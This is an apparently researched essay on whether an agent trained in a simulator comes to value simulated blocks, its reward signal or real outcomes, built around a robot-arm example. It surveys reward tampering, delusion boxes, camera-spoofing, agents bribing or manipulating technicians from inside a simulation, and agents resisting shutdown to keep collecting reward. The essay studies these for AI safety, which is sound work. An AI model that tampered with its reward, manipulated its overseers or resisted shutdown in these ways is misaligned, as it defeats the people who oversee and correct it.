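# Whether agents trained in simulators come to value simulated or real outcomes

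## Three things a goal learned in a simulator could be about

A simulator is a program that computes how a modelled world responds to an agent's actions. Engineers train robots in simulators because a simulated arm can drop a block a million times without breaking anything, and developers now train software agents in them too. The agent earns a score when something happens in the simulated world, such as a simulated block landing in a simulated bin. If the agent becomes good at this, its goal might be about simulated blocks, the score, or the real blocks in real bins that the designers care about. Philosophers call what a goal is about its referent. Which referent, if any, does an agent's goal get from training in a simulator?

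The question has become more practical as simulated training has spread. Xu (2026) notes in *AI Agent Systems* that simulation can give robots abundant practice in the low-level control of movement. Developers also use simulation to train language-model agents, in which a model trained on text chooses actions such as running code or querying a database. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 artificial environments, built from code and databases to resemble everyday situations, and reports that agents trained only in such environments generalised well on three outside benchmarks. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a language model simulates both the environment and the user who makes the request. An agent trained this way may later handle real files for real customers, so it matters whether its goal extends to those real outcomes.

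### How the arm learns

One example is a robot arm that learns to put blocks in a bin. *robosuite* (Zhu, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator with a similar task, in which a single arm has to move four objects, each into its own container. A simpler version, with identical blocks and one bin, is enough here.

At each step the simulator holds a *state*, a complete description of the positions and velocities of the arm's joints and the blocks. The agent receives an *observation*, which in robosuite can be quantities like these or an image from a simulated camera. It responds with an *action*, such as a small shift in the gripper's target position. A controller converts the action into torques at the joints, a physics engine computes the next state, and simulated sensors produce the next observation. The simulator also returns the *reward signal*, a number that the training process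 uses to adjust the agent. In the bin task the reward is +1 when a block comes to rest in the bin, −1 when a block leaves it, and 0 at every other step.

The rule that leads from observations to actions is the *policy*. Here it is a neural network, a function whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. The textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, treats a policy as a probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

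r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. For the bin task let γ equal 1, so that only the plain sum matters.

Reinforcement learning searches for such a policy by trial and error, without demonstrations of a correct grasp. At first the arm flails, and a block occasionally falls into the bin. The training algorithm then changes the parameters to make the actions that led up to the reward more likely in similar states. Hundreds of small movements may precede a single reward, so much of the difficulty is in working out which ones contributed to it. After enough repetitions, the arm fills the bin reliably.

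The policy takes the state, or an observation of it, as input, while the reward goes to the algorithm that adjusts the policy. Nobody has to compute the reward once training stops.

### Goals that designers write and goals that training produces

Gammelli and colleagues write that a reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". This correctly describes what the designers have specified, but the trained network may have a different goal.

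Designers can also write a goal directly into an agent. A planning program could list thousands of possible movements, predict the result of each with the physics engine, and carry out the one that leaves the most blocks in the bin. Anyone could check what that program's goal refers to by finding the line of code that counts the blocks and seeing which variables it uses. A trained policy has no such line, and whatever goal it has is implicit in parameters that happened to earn reward.

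*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made this distinction standard in AI safety. It separates the criterion by which training selects a system from the objective, if any, that the trained system pursues. In its toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent could head for either, because after training its actions depend only on what it has learned and not on the reward criterion. Competently pursuing the red objects would be goal misgeneralisation. The block arm's case is a subtler version of the same ambiguity, because a simulated block and a real one may look the same to the camera, whereas a door and a red object look different.

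In this report, an agent's learned goal, or what it "values", is whatever its choices reliably bring about across situations, including new ones. This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective, the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. An agent can have a goal in this sense without having feelings or storing a representation of the goal. Similarly, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats describing a system as seeking some outcome as a way to model its inputs and outputs, without claiming that anything shaped like a motive exists inside it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a more demanding definition, on which a policy has goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of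 outcomes.

A known weakness of the modest sense is that it can be empty. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, namely to behave like a bottle cap. We avoid this by requiring the system to bring about the same outcome in varied and unfamiliar circumstances, using different movements where needed. An arm that repeats one memorised trajectory wherever the blocks lie hardly has a goal about blocks.

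### Three candidates and why they agree

For an arm that does meet the demand, here are three goals that it might have learned:

- U_sim counts simulated blocks in simulated bins.
- U_rew adds up the reward signal.
- U_world counts blocks in bins in the real world, and the agent takes the blocks it meets in training for blocks of that kind.

A history is a complete record of one training episode. Let n_t be the number of simulated blocks in the bin after step t of an episode that lasts T steps. The value of U_sim for a history is the final count, n_T. The reward at each step is the change in the count, n_t − n_(t−1). The bin starts empty, so these changes add up to n_T, and U_rew is also n_T. The agent takes each simulated block for a real one, so it believes that the bin holds n_T real blocks and that U_world is n_T too.

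If the arm bins three blocks in one history, and in another bins two and then knocks one out (for rewards of +1, +1 and −1), all three goals give the first history a 3 and the second a 1. The goals also agree on every other history, so every policy has the same expected score under each goal, and a policy that is best for one is best for all. Neither longer training nor larger rewards would change this. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the general point that a process that selects for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If one of the three goals is more likely to emerge, it must be for some other reason, such as which goals are easiest for a network to represent.

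U_world ranks training histories the same way as the other two only because the agent's world model, its learned model of how its surroundings work, mistakenly represents the simulated blocks as real. No real block moves during training, so an agent that had this goal and knew the truth would regard every training history as equally good, apart from any effect on what happened later.

Researchers who try to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour face a related difficulty. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that infinitely many reward functions may fit one policy in one fixed environment. Trivially, a constant reward fits any policy, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Even with unlimited data, several reward functions can fit equally well, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note in *Invariance in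 Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). These results concern what an observer can infer and do not by themselves show what a network will learn. But Amin and Singh's remedy, which is to let the observer watch the agent in several environments of the observer's choosing, also applies to the arm.

### Where the goals part

The proof that the goals agree assumes that the scoring code counts correctly, that someone computes a reward, that the only blocks at stake are the ones in the simulator, and that the agent believes those blocks are real. Dropping any one of these assumptions gives a separating case, a situation in which the goals lead to different actions.

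| Separating case | U_sim | U_rew | U_world |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scoring bug.** The code adds a point when a block enters the bin but no longer subtracts one when a block leaves. | Put every block in and leave it there. | Lift one block out and drop it back in, over and over. | Put every block in and leave it there. |
| **Deployment without reward.** The arm stands in a real workshop and knows it. Nobody computes a reward. | No reason to touch the real blocks. | No preference between one movement and another. | Put the real blocks in the bin. |
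| **Million-block offer.** The agent can have one real block put in a real bin, or have a computer run a simulation with a million blocks in bins. Neither choice affects its reward. | Choose the simulation. | Indifferent. | Choose the real block. |
| **Discovery.** During training the agent learns that its surroundings are simulated. | Carry on filling the bin. | Carry on with whatever raises the reward. | Stop counting these blocks, and act for real ones if any action can reach them. |

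The scoring bug distinguishes U_rew from U_sim and U_world, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other. It works best as a test when it appears after the arm has learned the task. If the bug is present from the start and the arm stumbles on it, training will reinforce the lifting and dropping, and the three goals will never have called for the same behavior.

In practice, a system has scored well without producing the outcome the score was meant to measure. Ngo and colleagues recount an experiment in which human judges rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and the policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded when it finds no mess and so switches off its own vision. Interfering in this way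 with how the reward is produced is known as wireheading. Neither example shows what the system's goal refers to, because training on a faulty score favours the faulty behaviour whatever the goal behind it.

It is also unclear which reward U_rew refers to. Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish the reward stored in a log file from the reward that the algorithm uses to update the network. The two normally match, but an agent that could edit the log would have to choose between them, and the phrase "sums the reward signal" leaves unclear which one it would pursue.

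In the workshop, the arm's behaviour depends heavily on what it can detect. An arm with U_sim that mistakes the workshop for another simulation will fill the bin as diligently as an arm with U_world, which is the reverse of the training mistake. An arm with U_rew will also fill the bin if it expects to be rewarded. The absence of reward can therefore distinguish the goals only if the agent can detect that absence. Turner uses a cleaner contrast to define a reward optimiser, as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

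The million-block offer is a thought experiment that a language-model agent could understand but a block-sorting arm could not. It is the most direct way to set simulated outcomes against real ones, but because the number is so large, refusing is stronger evidence than accepting. An agent that values a simulated block at a thousandth of a real one would still choose the million simulated blocks over one real block, since together they would be worth a thousand real blocks to it. Accepting is therefore compatible with caring mostly about real blocks, while refusing implies that simulated blocks count for almost nothing. The exception is that U_sim might cover only the simulator in which the agent trained, in which case the agent would also have no use for blocks in a new simulation.

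An agent's goal is hardest to infer from its behavior after it discovers that it is in a simulator. An agent with U_world may still have good reason to fill the simulated bin if good results in training get it installed in a real workshop. All three goals then lead to the same movements again. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to break the link between performance in the simulator and later deployment, and the agent would have to believe that the link was broken.

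## The view that the goal is about the simulated world

Every block the arm moves in training is simulated, so the most literal answer is that its goal is about simulated blocks. An arm with U_sim has learned to value exactly the kind of outcome it produced in training. People who take this view often add that an agent whose goal lies inside a simulation has no reason to interfere with anything outside it. That claim needs its own argument, because a hand-written goal might keep an agent inside its simulation even if training never produces such a goal.

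### Hibbard's test world

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argues for confinement in mathematical terms. It proposes running a powerful AI in a simulated copy of the human world and then looking at the future it brought about, so that designers can examine the AI before it acts on anything real. The simulation is meant to show what sort of world the AI would steer towards, so it doesn't have to predict the real future accurately.

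The simulated world comes from data. A separate learning system watches people, physical objects and a number of safe, human-level AIs that talk with the people, and so builds up a long record of observations and actions. Call this record, translated into the simulator's own symbols, h′_p. Equation 9.1 then selects a program to serve as the simulated world:

q′_p = the program q′ that maximises P(h′_p | q′) · ρ(q′)

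Here P(h′_p | q′) is the probability that program q′ would have produced the record, and ρ(q′) is the program's prior probability, assigned before looking at the record. Equation 9.2 uses the selected program q′_p to give each possible history h′ the probability ρ′(h′) = P(h′ | q′_p).

The AI under test is a policy π′ that takes the history so far and returns an action. Equations 9.3 and 9.4 let the policy and the simulated world take turns:

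next action: a′ = π′(h′)

next observation: o′, with probability ρ′(o′ | h′a′)

The loop adds each action and observation to the history and repeats until a fixed end time, which Hibbard calls *future*. In the bin task, h′ would be a record of camera images and gripper movements, q′_p would serve as the physics engine, and *future* would be step T.

The agent's utility function gives each history a number according to how good it is for the agent. Hibbard defines this function over simulated histories alone. For the arm, this would mean writing in U_sim by hand, so no fact about a real block could raise or lower the score.

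### Knowing about the outside without wanting anything from it

Such an agent may well work out that it is in a simulation, because its world is modelled on one in which people were building a system for testing AIs. If its utility function concerned the real world, this discovery would be dangerous, because the agent might choose its simulated actions to manipulate the people who study the run. Hibbard argues that an agent with a utility function over simulated histories has no motive to act in the real world for its own sake. It wouldn't fake good behaviour to be let out, because being let out has no value to it.

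He warns against imagining oneself in the agent's place. A person shut inside a simulation would want to escape because the things people care about are outside. But people who learn that a simulated world exists don't usually want to move into it, and an agent whose goals are about the simulated world has as little reason to move into the real one.

Hibbard allows one exception: the real world can be useful to the agent as a means. People outside the simulation can alter it, so the agent might offer to act for them in the real world if they change the simulation to suit it. The offer could appear as speech or writing in the simulated scene, where a user would see it. For example, an arm that could manage nine blocks on its own might offer to work for a technician who types in a thousand more.

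Hibbard's remedy is to finish the run before anyone looks at it, so that the technician can no longer add to the count. An agent that has worked out that it is in a test can also work out that any offer it makes will come too late. Hibbard worries more that people might see what a capable agent could do for them and release it without being asked.

The remedy works only if the utility function covers nothing after the run ends. If the arm cares about full bins in every simulation, including later ones, it could still benefit from an offer that a technician reads after the run, as long as the technician agrees to start new simulations with the bins already full. Hibbard excludes this by writing the end time into the definition. *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*, an essay proposing an AI whose preferences concern only a virtual room with a virtual patient, excludes it by requiring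 that the AI not care about future versions of itself working on similar problems. Ordinary training includes no such condition. An arm that also cares about later episodes earns just as much reward as one that doesn't, as long as this never changes how it handles the blocks in front of it.

### Programs that stay on the board

Game-playing programs seem to show that very capable systems can keep to a small formal world. Everitt (2018) cites AlphaZero, a single algorithm that reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. To choose a move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations from the current position, and a neural network trained on games against itself estimates the likely result from the positions reached. Every step in this search leads from one board position to another, so the search never includes actions such as distracting the opponent or acquiring a faster computer.

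The comparison with the arm is weaker than it looks, partly because a chess game on a screen is as much a game of chess as one played with wooden pieces, so a program that wins simulated games wins real ones. But Juul (2019) points out in *Virtual Reality* that virtual objects always reproduce only some features of their originals. A simulated block may have weight and friction but no grain to splinter and nothing inside it. U_sim and U_world can therefore differ for blocks in a way that they hardly can for chess.

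AlphaZero's search contains only chess, which also explains why it does nothing outside the game, whatever its goal. Hibbard himself describes, in an early chapter, a machine whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible. It might dismantle human infrastructure, and even human bodies, to get matter for larger circuits, and it might smash a stronger chess machine. Both machines aim to win at chess, but they differ in what they can model and do. AlphaZero is therefore poor evidence about how a more general system with the same goal would behave.

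Readers of *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* argued over the same point. One described an AI whose only goal is to win a shooting game, so it looks up the other players' identities and intimidates them through the game's chat. Another replied that the proposed AI would have a fixed model of the virtual room and would treat the whole task as a very large math problem. That reply seems right for a planner with a fixed model. But such a planner could never correct a mistake in its model, and the first reader thought this made it a poor AI.

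### A simulated block is a state of a computer

When a simulated block comes to rest in the bin, a real machine's memory holds a particular pattern of charge. If somebody cuts the power, both the pattern and the block disappear. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts an agent that stands apart from its environment, and never needs to reason about its own parts, with one that is a physical system made of parts that something else can modify. The simulated arm resembles the detached agent if one looks only at the simulation, but the computer running it is physical. Bennett (2023) similarly objects to theories that treat an AI as pure software, because the behaviour of software depends on the hardware that interprets it.

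This gives an arm with U_sim reasons to act on the real world. Suppose that it understands its situation and has some way of sending the technician a message. Left alone, it will finish with nine blocks in the bin. It believes that there is an even chance that the technician will stop the run early, with only four blocks in, and its goal counts whatever is in the bin at the end. If it simply carries on, the expected count is

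½ × 9 + ½ × 4 = 6.5.

Suppose that asking the technician to wait is certain to work but takes up the time needed for one block, leaving time for eight. Eight is more than the 6.5 blocks the arm would otherwise expect, so it asks. The arm doesn't value real blocks or the technician, but it still tries to influence a real person. Finishing the run before anyone looks would not prevent this, because the arm has a reason to influence the technician during the run.

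With more knowledge and more ways to act, an agent making the same calculation could choose to protect the power supply, or to add memory so that the simulation can hold more blocks. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* compares this to mining. People evolved no special concern for what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig enormous pits there because they want things made of metal. An AI that cared only about digital things would still have uses for matter and energy. The block arm in the running example can do none of this, because it has no model of the technician and controls only a gripper. Developers remove both limits when they give an agent broader knowledge and an internet connection.

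A defender of confinement can adopt a version of U_sim in which the goal concerns the simulation as a mathematical object, not the contents of a computer's memory. Given a starting state, a sequence of actions and any random numbers the program uses, the simulator's rules determine how many blocks end up in the bin, much as the rules of arithmetic determine a sum. A technician who types in a thousand extra blocks is then running a different program, so the bribe doesn't raise the count the arm cares about. A power cut doesn't change that count either, so an arm with this goal would have no reason to protect the computer for the sake of the blocks.

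An agent whose goal is about the simulated world might still want a bigger computer to think with. Extra circuits don't change the rules of chess, but Hibbard's chess machine wants them because they would help it find better moves. Designers would have to narrow the goal again, to what the agent can achieve as its current program, and this is hard to do without the goal extending to the real world. *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* describes a failed attempt using an AI that aims not to modify itself. Such an AI also has reason to stop other people from modifying it, which is already a preference about the real world.

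The essay's replacement gives the AI a shutdown button and two hypotheses. Either its model of the virtual world is exactly correct, or random bits in that world sometimes flip, which could happen only if something outside were interfering with the program. If the model is correct, the AI receives its ordinary utility, between 0 and 1. If bits are flipping, it receives a fixed 2. In both cases the utility shrinks with every step that the button is not pressed. Once the AI considers interference likely enough, it shuts itself down, because waiting would lose more utility than further work could gain. By the essay's own account, the formula may need improving. Even if it works as intended, somebody has to build it in, and a reward for putting blocks in a bin would not produce it.

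### Why training might produce such a goal anyway

Hibbard writes the utility function himself, whereas training only shapes whatever goal the arm ends up with. In his set-up, simulated observations and actions correspond one to one with real ones, so every simulated history has a possible real twin with the same images and movements but a real camera and gripper. The utility function is about the simulation because Hibbard stipulates that it applies to the simulated history and not to the twin. A trained network comes with no such stipulation. It will respond identically to the simulator and the workshop if they send it identical numbers, so something else would have to tie its goal to simulated blocks in particular.

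The philosopher Hilary Putnam supplied a candidate when he asked whether we might all be brains in vats. He imagined a brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat, while a computer feeds it experiences just like an ordinary person's. The brain seems to see a tree and thinks, "Here is a tree." Putnam's premise is that a word refers to a thing only if the speaker has the right sort of causal connection with it, and that a mental picture that resembles the thing is not enough. The brain has never had any contact with trees, so its word "tree" refers to whatever in its vat regularly prompts the word, and its thought is true even though there is no tree. The brain also cannot express the suspicion that it is in a vat, because its word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats.

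The same reasoning applies to the arm. Only simulated blocks have ever triggered the network activity that serves as its concept of a block. On Putnam's premise, that activity refers to simulated blocks, and a goal built from it is U_sim. If so, the arm is right about the blocks in front of it, and the argument avoids the mistake that U_world requires.

This view requires simulated blocks for the goal to refer to. David Chalmers argues in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that if we are living in a lifelong simulation, the objects around us are real. He holds that photons are whatever plays the role that physics gives to photons, and that in a simulation certain digital things play that role. Terry Horgan objects, relying on the intuition that a brain in a vat is wrong about nearly everything. Chalmers replies by separating how things look from what it takes for an ordinary judgement to be true.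 An apple looks coated in a simple, primitive redness, and it is still red even though science has found no such property. By the same standard, "the block is in the bin" can be true in a simulator even though nothing there occupies space in the way it appears to.

This gives U_sim only limited support. If "block" means whatever plays the role of a block, then the arm's goal extends to the real blocks in the workshop, since they play that role there. The exclusive form of U_sim needs a narrower reading, on which the role only determines what the word refers to, and the word keeps referring to that thing even if something else plays the role. Chalmers's account of space is of this narrower kind, since he allows that something that isn't space could have played space's role. But only simulated blocks played the role of blocks in the arm's training, so the training gives no evidence about which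 reading fits the arm.

His position is also hard to reconcile with confinement. On this account, as the philosopher Beisbart explains it, a digital object consists of computational processes in the hardware. An arm that cares about digital objects therefore cares about what happens in a physical computer, and has the same reasons to look after that computer as in the technician example.

In *Illusory world skepticism*, Schneider accepts that simulated worlds are real in Chalmers's sense but denies that this makes them trustworthy. Her example is Pandora, a superintelligent AI that builds a simulated world with invented laws and a fake history in order to deceive its inhabitants. The objects in that world exist, but the inhabitants have false beliefs about it. Schneider calls a simulation "illusory" only if its makers intend to deceive, and she contrasts such simulations with climate models,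 whose makers aim for accuracy. A robot simulator is like a climate model in this respect, because its engineers want it to match the workshop as closely as possible.

Her distinction between whether a thing exists and whether it is as one believes is useful even without a deceiver. An arm could be right that there is a block on the table and wrong that the table is in a workshop. This error hardly matters if the arm's goal concerns only what is on the table. A similar error matters much more for a language-model agent that learned to help customers when another program was playing all of them. The digital customer exists, in the sense that Chalmers defends, but it may have no needs that anybody could meet. If the agent's goal is to help someone who has needs, a digital customer without needs doesn't satisfy that goal, even though it is real.

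### What the arm has been in contact with

Putnam's premise also fails to single out the simulated block. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism*, he suggested three things that the envatted brain's "tree" might refer to: the tree in the brain's stream of experience, the electrical impulses that produce the experience, and the features of the computer program that produce the impulses. For the arm, these correspond roughly to the appearance of a block in the camera image, the numbers that reach the network, and the simulator's variables for the block's position. Only the last gives U_sim, since a convincing picture of a full bin, for example, would satisfy a goal about the appearance.

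The causal chain goes back further than the simulator. Engineers who had handled real blocks chose the sizes, weights and friction of the simulated ones, so real blocks had some influence on everything the arm learned. Putnam excluded this complication from his example by supposing that the vats and their machinery came about by chance, with no programmer who had ever seen a tree. Language models have a more direct link to the real world, because people who have seen trees wrote much of the text that the models learn from. Someone who accepts the causal premise could trace the chain back to real objects and conclude that the goal is U_world.

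The chain in the other direction, from the simulated block to the network's parameters, passes through the code that computes the reward. A defender of U_sim can reply that the policy never observes the reward, and that an internal state can hardly refer to something it never responds to. That reply works if reference depends on what triggers a state from moment to moment. It fails if reference depends on how the state came about, as in teleosemantics, which ties what a state represents to the function it was selected for. The arm's concept of a block took its present form because some movements earned +1 and others earned nothing, and the reward code computed those numbers.

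## The view that the goal is about the reward signal

The code that computes the arm's reward runs on a real computer, alongside the simulator. An arm with U_rew, the goal of maximising the total reward signal, would therefore care about a number in a real machine, and about simulated blocks only as a way to raise that number. Most of the formal arguments for expecting such a goal are about idealised agents that maximise reward by definition. They show what a reward-maximiser would do, but not whether training turns a network into one, which is disputed separately.

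### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what very capable agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. Their set-up has an inner environment, which contains the task, and a *delusion box*, any mechanism that lets the agent change what the environment sends it. If the inner environment produces the observation o′_t at step t, the agent receives

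o_t = d_t(o′_t)

where d_t is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first the program passes every observation on unchanged. For the arm, a delusion box might be a way of editing the camera image and the reward before either arrives.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that learn about their environment and pick the action with the highest expected utility, but have different utility functions.

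| Agent | Source of utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement-learning** | The reward in its latest observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum of 1 |
| **Goal-seeking** | Reaching a goal defined by its observations | Yes, if faking the observations is quicker than earning them |
| **Prediction-seeking** | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to feed itself a predictable sequence |
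| **Knowledge-seeking** | Ruling out theories about its environment | Not consistently, because its own fakes teach it nothing about the inner environment |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to having one, and let r̄ be the reward per step, between 0 and 1, that it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Honest work is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, on the generous assumption that it earns the full reward whenever there is no box. Using the box comes out ahead once

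P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that there is one.

The goal-seeking agent is more instructive because its utility function doesn't include reward. An arm of this kind might aim for a camera image of a full bin, with each step of delay halving the value of getting it. If it can fake the image in three steps and fill the bin in ten, it will use the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128. Any goal about the agent's own inputs can therefore lead to wireheading, even if the goal isn't about reward. U_sim and U_world are about the blocks themselves rather than the camera image, so an arm that had either goal and understood the box would know that faking the image doesn't put blocks in a bin.

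Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can alter the agent's program. An agent that can give itself the maximum reward has nothing more to gain, but it can still lose the program that collects the reward. They argue that, in a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box has the same best policy as an agent that aims only to preserve its own code. A goal about the reward signal could therefore give an agent reason to resist anyone who might switch it off.

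### Two explanations for the same reward

The reinforcement-learning agent in the delusion-box argument values reward by definition. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from a more favourable position, in which the reward is meant to inform the agent about something else. Cohen describes the set-up in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number off the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience which actions raise its reward.

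Two models of the world fit that experience equally well:

- In the *distant-state model*, the reward depends on the number on the box, and so on how good the world is.
- In the *received-number model*, the reward depends on the number that reaches the agent, whatever the box displays.

The two models predict the same rewards as long as the camera has a clear view of the box. The agent could test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The distant-state model predicts that the reward will still match the box, while the received-number model predicts a reward of 1. The agent will get a 1, because the program reads whatever number is in front of the camera. Every reward the agent observes is a number it has received, so no observation can count against the received-number model. After the experiment, an agent trying to maximise reward will keep the card where it is.

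The experiment can be worth running even if the agent thinks that the received-number model is probably false. Suppose it gives that model a probability of 1%, earns 0.6 per step from honest work, and plans 10,000 steps ahead. One step with the card costs it at most 0.6 in lost reward. If the received-number model is right, the card adds 0.4 at every later step, so the expected gain is

0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40.

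An agent that planned only ten steps ahead would expect to gain 0.04 and would leave the card alone. Cohen and colleagues discuss this kind of myopia among possible remedies, along with imitation of people and risk aversion. They have concerns about each, and a myopic agent is a poor choice for long projects.

The full argument, which ends with the agent taking control of its reward against human opposition, needs six assumptions:

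1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the distant-state model.
4. The experiment is cheap.
5. An agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out.
6. An advanced agent can beat weaker ones, including people, at any contest that it is possible to win.

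Several of these fail for the block arm. It forms no hypotheses about where reward comes from, and its policy never receives the reward as an input. It can't run the experiment, because moving a simulated gripper gives it no access to the scoring code. It may also have a strong bias towards the distant-state model. Cohen expects such a bias in an agent that has only ever seen chess boards, and the arm's world of blocks and one bin is hardly richer than chess. For the chess agent, a model in which the world is a chess board and winning brings reward is much simpler than one that includes the Earth, a computer and the memory cell that stores the result.

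The agent must also keep learning from reward. If developers freeze the arm's parameters before it reaches the workshop, it will never learn what a card in front of the lens does. A language-model agent that practised office work in a simulated company comes closer to meeting the assumptions, because it can run code and learn within a single task, and it was trained on text about how developers score models.

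For either agent, the argument counts equally against U_sim and U_world, since simulated blocks and real ones are both distant states.

### Tampering with the counter and with the camera

An agent can interfere with its reward at more than one point. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these points with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from the agent's actions, through the things they affect, to the reward. Influencing something can be a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path from an action to the reward. An arm that works on real blocks, with a camera that feeds a scoring program, has three such paths:

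action → blocks in the bin → camera image → reward

action → scoring program → reward

action → camera → camera image → reward

The diagram has an arrow wherever an influence is possible, so a missing arrow rules one out. The designers want the arm to influence its reward through the blocks. Rewriting the scoring program instead is *reward function tampering*, and sticking a picture of a full bin on the lens is tampering with the program's inputs.

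An arm in an ordinary simulator has neither tampering path. The scoring code reads the blocks' positions from the simulator's state, and gripper movements can't change the code unless a bug lets them, as in some versions of Super Mario where certain moves run arbitrary code. Everitt and colleagues note that tampering can occur when an agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward. The arm acts in a simulated environment, while a real computer calculates its reward. It may never get a chance to tamper during training, and if it doesn't, its behaviour there can't show whether it would.

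Their first remedy for reward function tampering is *current-reward-function optimisation*. R(S_t; Θ_t) is the reward that the scoring program at step t gives to the state S_t. An ordinary agent choosing at step k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps, which it can raise by changing the later programs. The modified agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), so the program at step k scores every predicted future. An arm built this way gains nothing by rewriting the program to report a thousand blocks, because the current program would count no extra blocks in that future.

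This protects the present program even when it is wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid world in which the agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function favours rocks. Visiting a user corrects the function, and stepping on certain tiles alters it. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. A current-reward-function agent that foresees how a correction would change its later choices avoids the user and collects rocks. The agent behaves more safely if it plans on the false assumption that its present function will govern all its later choices. It then has no reason to avoid the user, and in the example it ends up collecting diamonds.

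The remedy also doesn't keep the arm from sticking a picture on the lens, because the present program would score the picture as a full bin. To address this, Everitt and colleagues use a proposal by Hibbard, which applies the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the blocks instead of to the image. An arm that has just put up the picture still believes that the bin is empty. But the scoring program must then read those beliefs, which is difficult when they are spread across a neural network. None of these designs corrects a reward function that rewards the wrong thing.

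An earlier proposal, by Everitt and Hutter (2016) in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, treats reward as evidence of what the designers want. The agent predicts both the number that its sensor will report and the reward that the designers would honestly give, and it may take only those actions after which the two predictions agree. Covering the lens with a card fails this test. The agent is almost certain that the sensor will report a 1, but it has no such confidence that the designers would give a 1 to an empty bin. With this restriction, the value of an action a becomes

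V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where B(s | a) is the probability that a leads to state s, C(u) is the probability that u is the designers' true utility function, and the sum runs over every s and u. The received number has dropped out. Without the restriction, the agent is an ordinary reward-maximiser again, even though it is learning about the designers' wishes. The proof covers a single action, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to choose C(u) reliably.

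### What reward does to a network

Everitt and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of what a trained network learns to pursue. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that it usually won't be reward.

Turner describes reward as an event that changes the network, which need not represent reward at all. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward an agent for putting trash in a can. The training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to the reward, which were about trash, cans and how to grasp things. If the agent later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a plan to get reward. An agent that already cares about tidying even has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and make the agent tidy less in the future.

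Theorems proving that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward seem to contradict him, but they typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action. Turner compares this to addiction, since even an extremely rewarding drug does not addict someone who never tries it. He accepts that an agent that hits the button by accident early in training might learn to press it, and he would keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it will do.

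The block arm fits this account well. Turner is discussing algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without a model that predicts the results of actions, and the arm learned this way. It can fill the bin without anything in its network representing the reward.

Cohen replied that some tasks are impossible to do well without seeking reward. For example, an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each, has to find out what raises the score in each game and then do more of it. Having learned this strategy, it might use it elsewhere. Turner's defenders answered that people chase high scores because they like games or enjoy winning, without valuing reward for its own sake. Cohen thinks this makes no difference because an agent that is chasing reward acts the same way whatever its deeper motive, but that is true only as long as the motive and the reward call for the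 same actions.

Turner and Cohen also draw different lessons from human behavior. Turner thinks reward shaped most human values, yet most people don't wirehead. Cohen attributes this to innate drives that didn't come from reward learning. On that view, people are poor evidence about a network without such drives.

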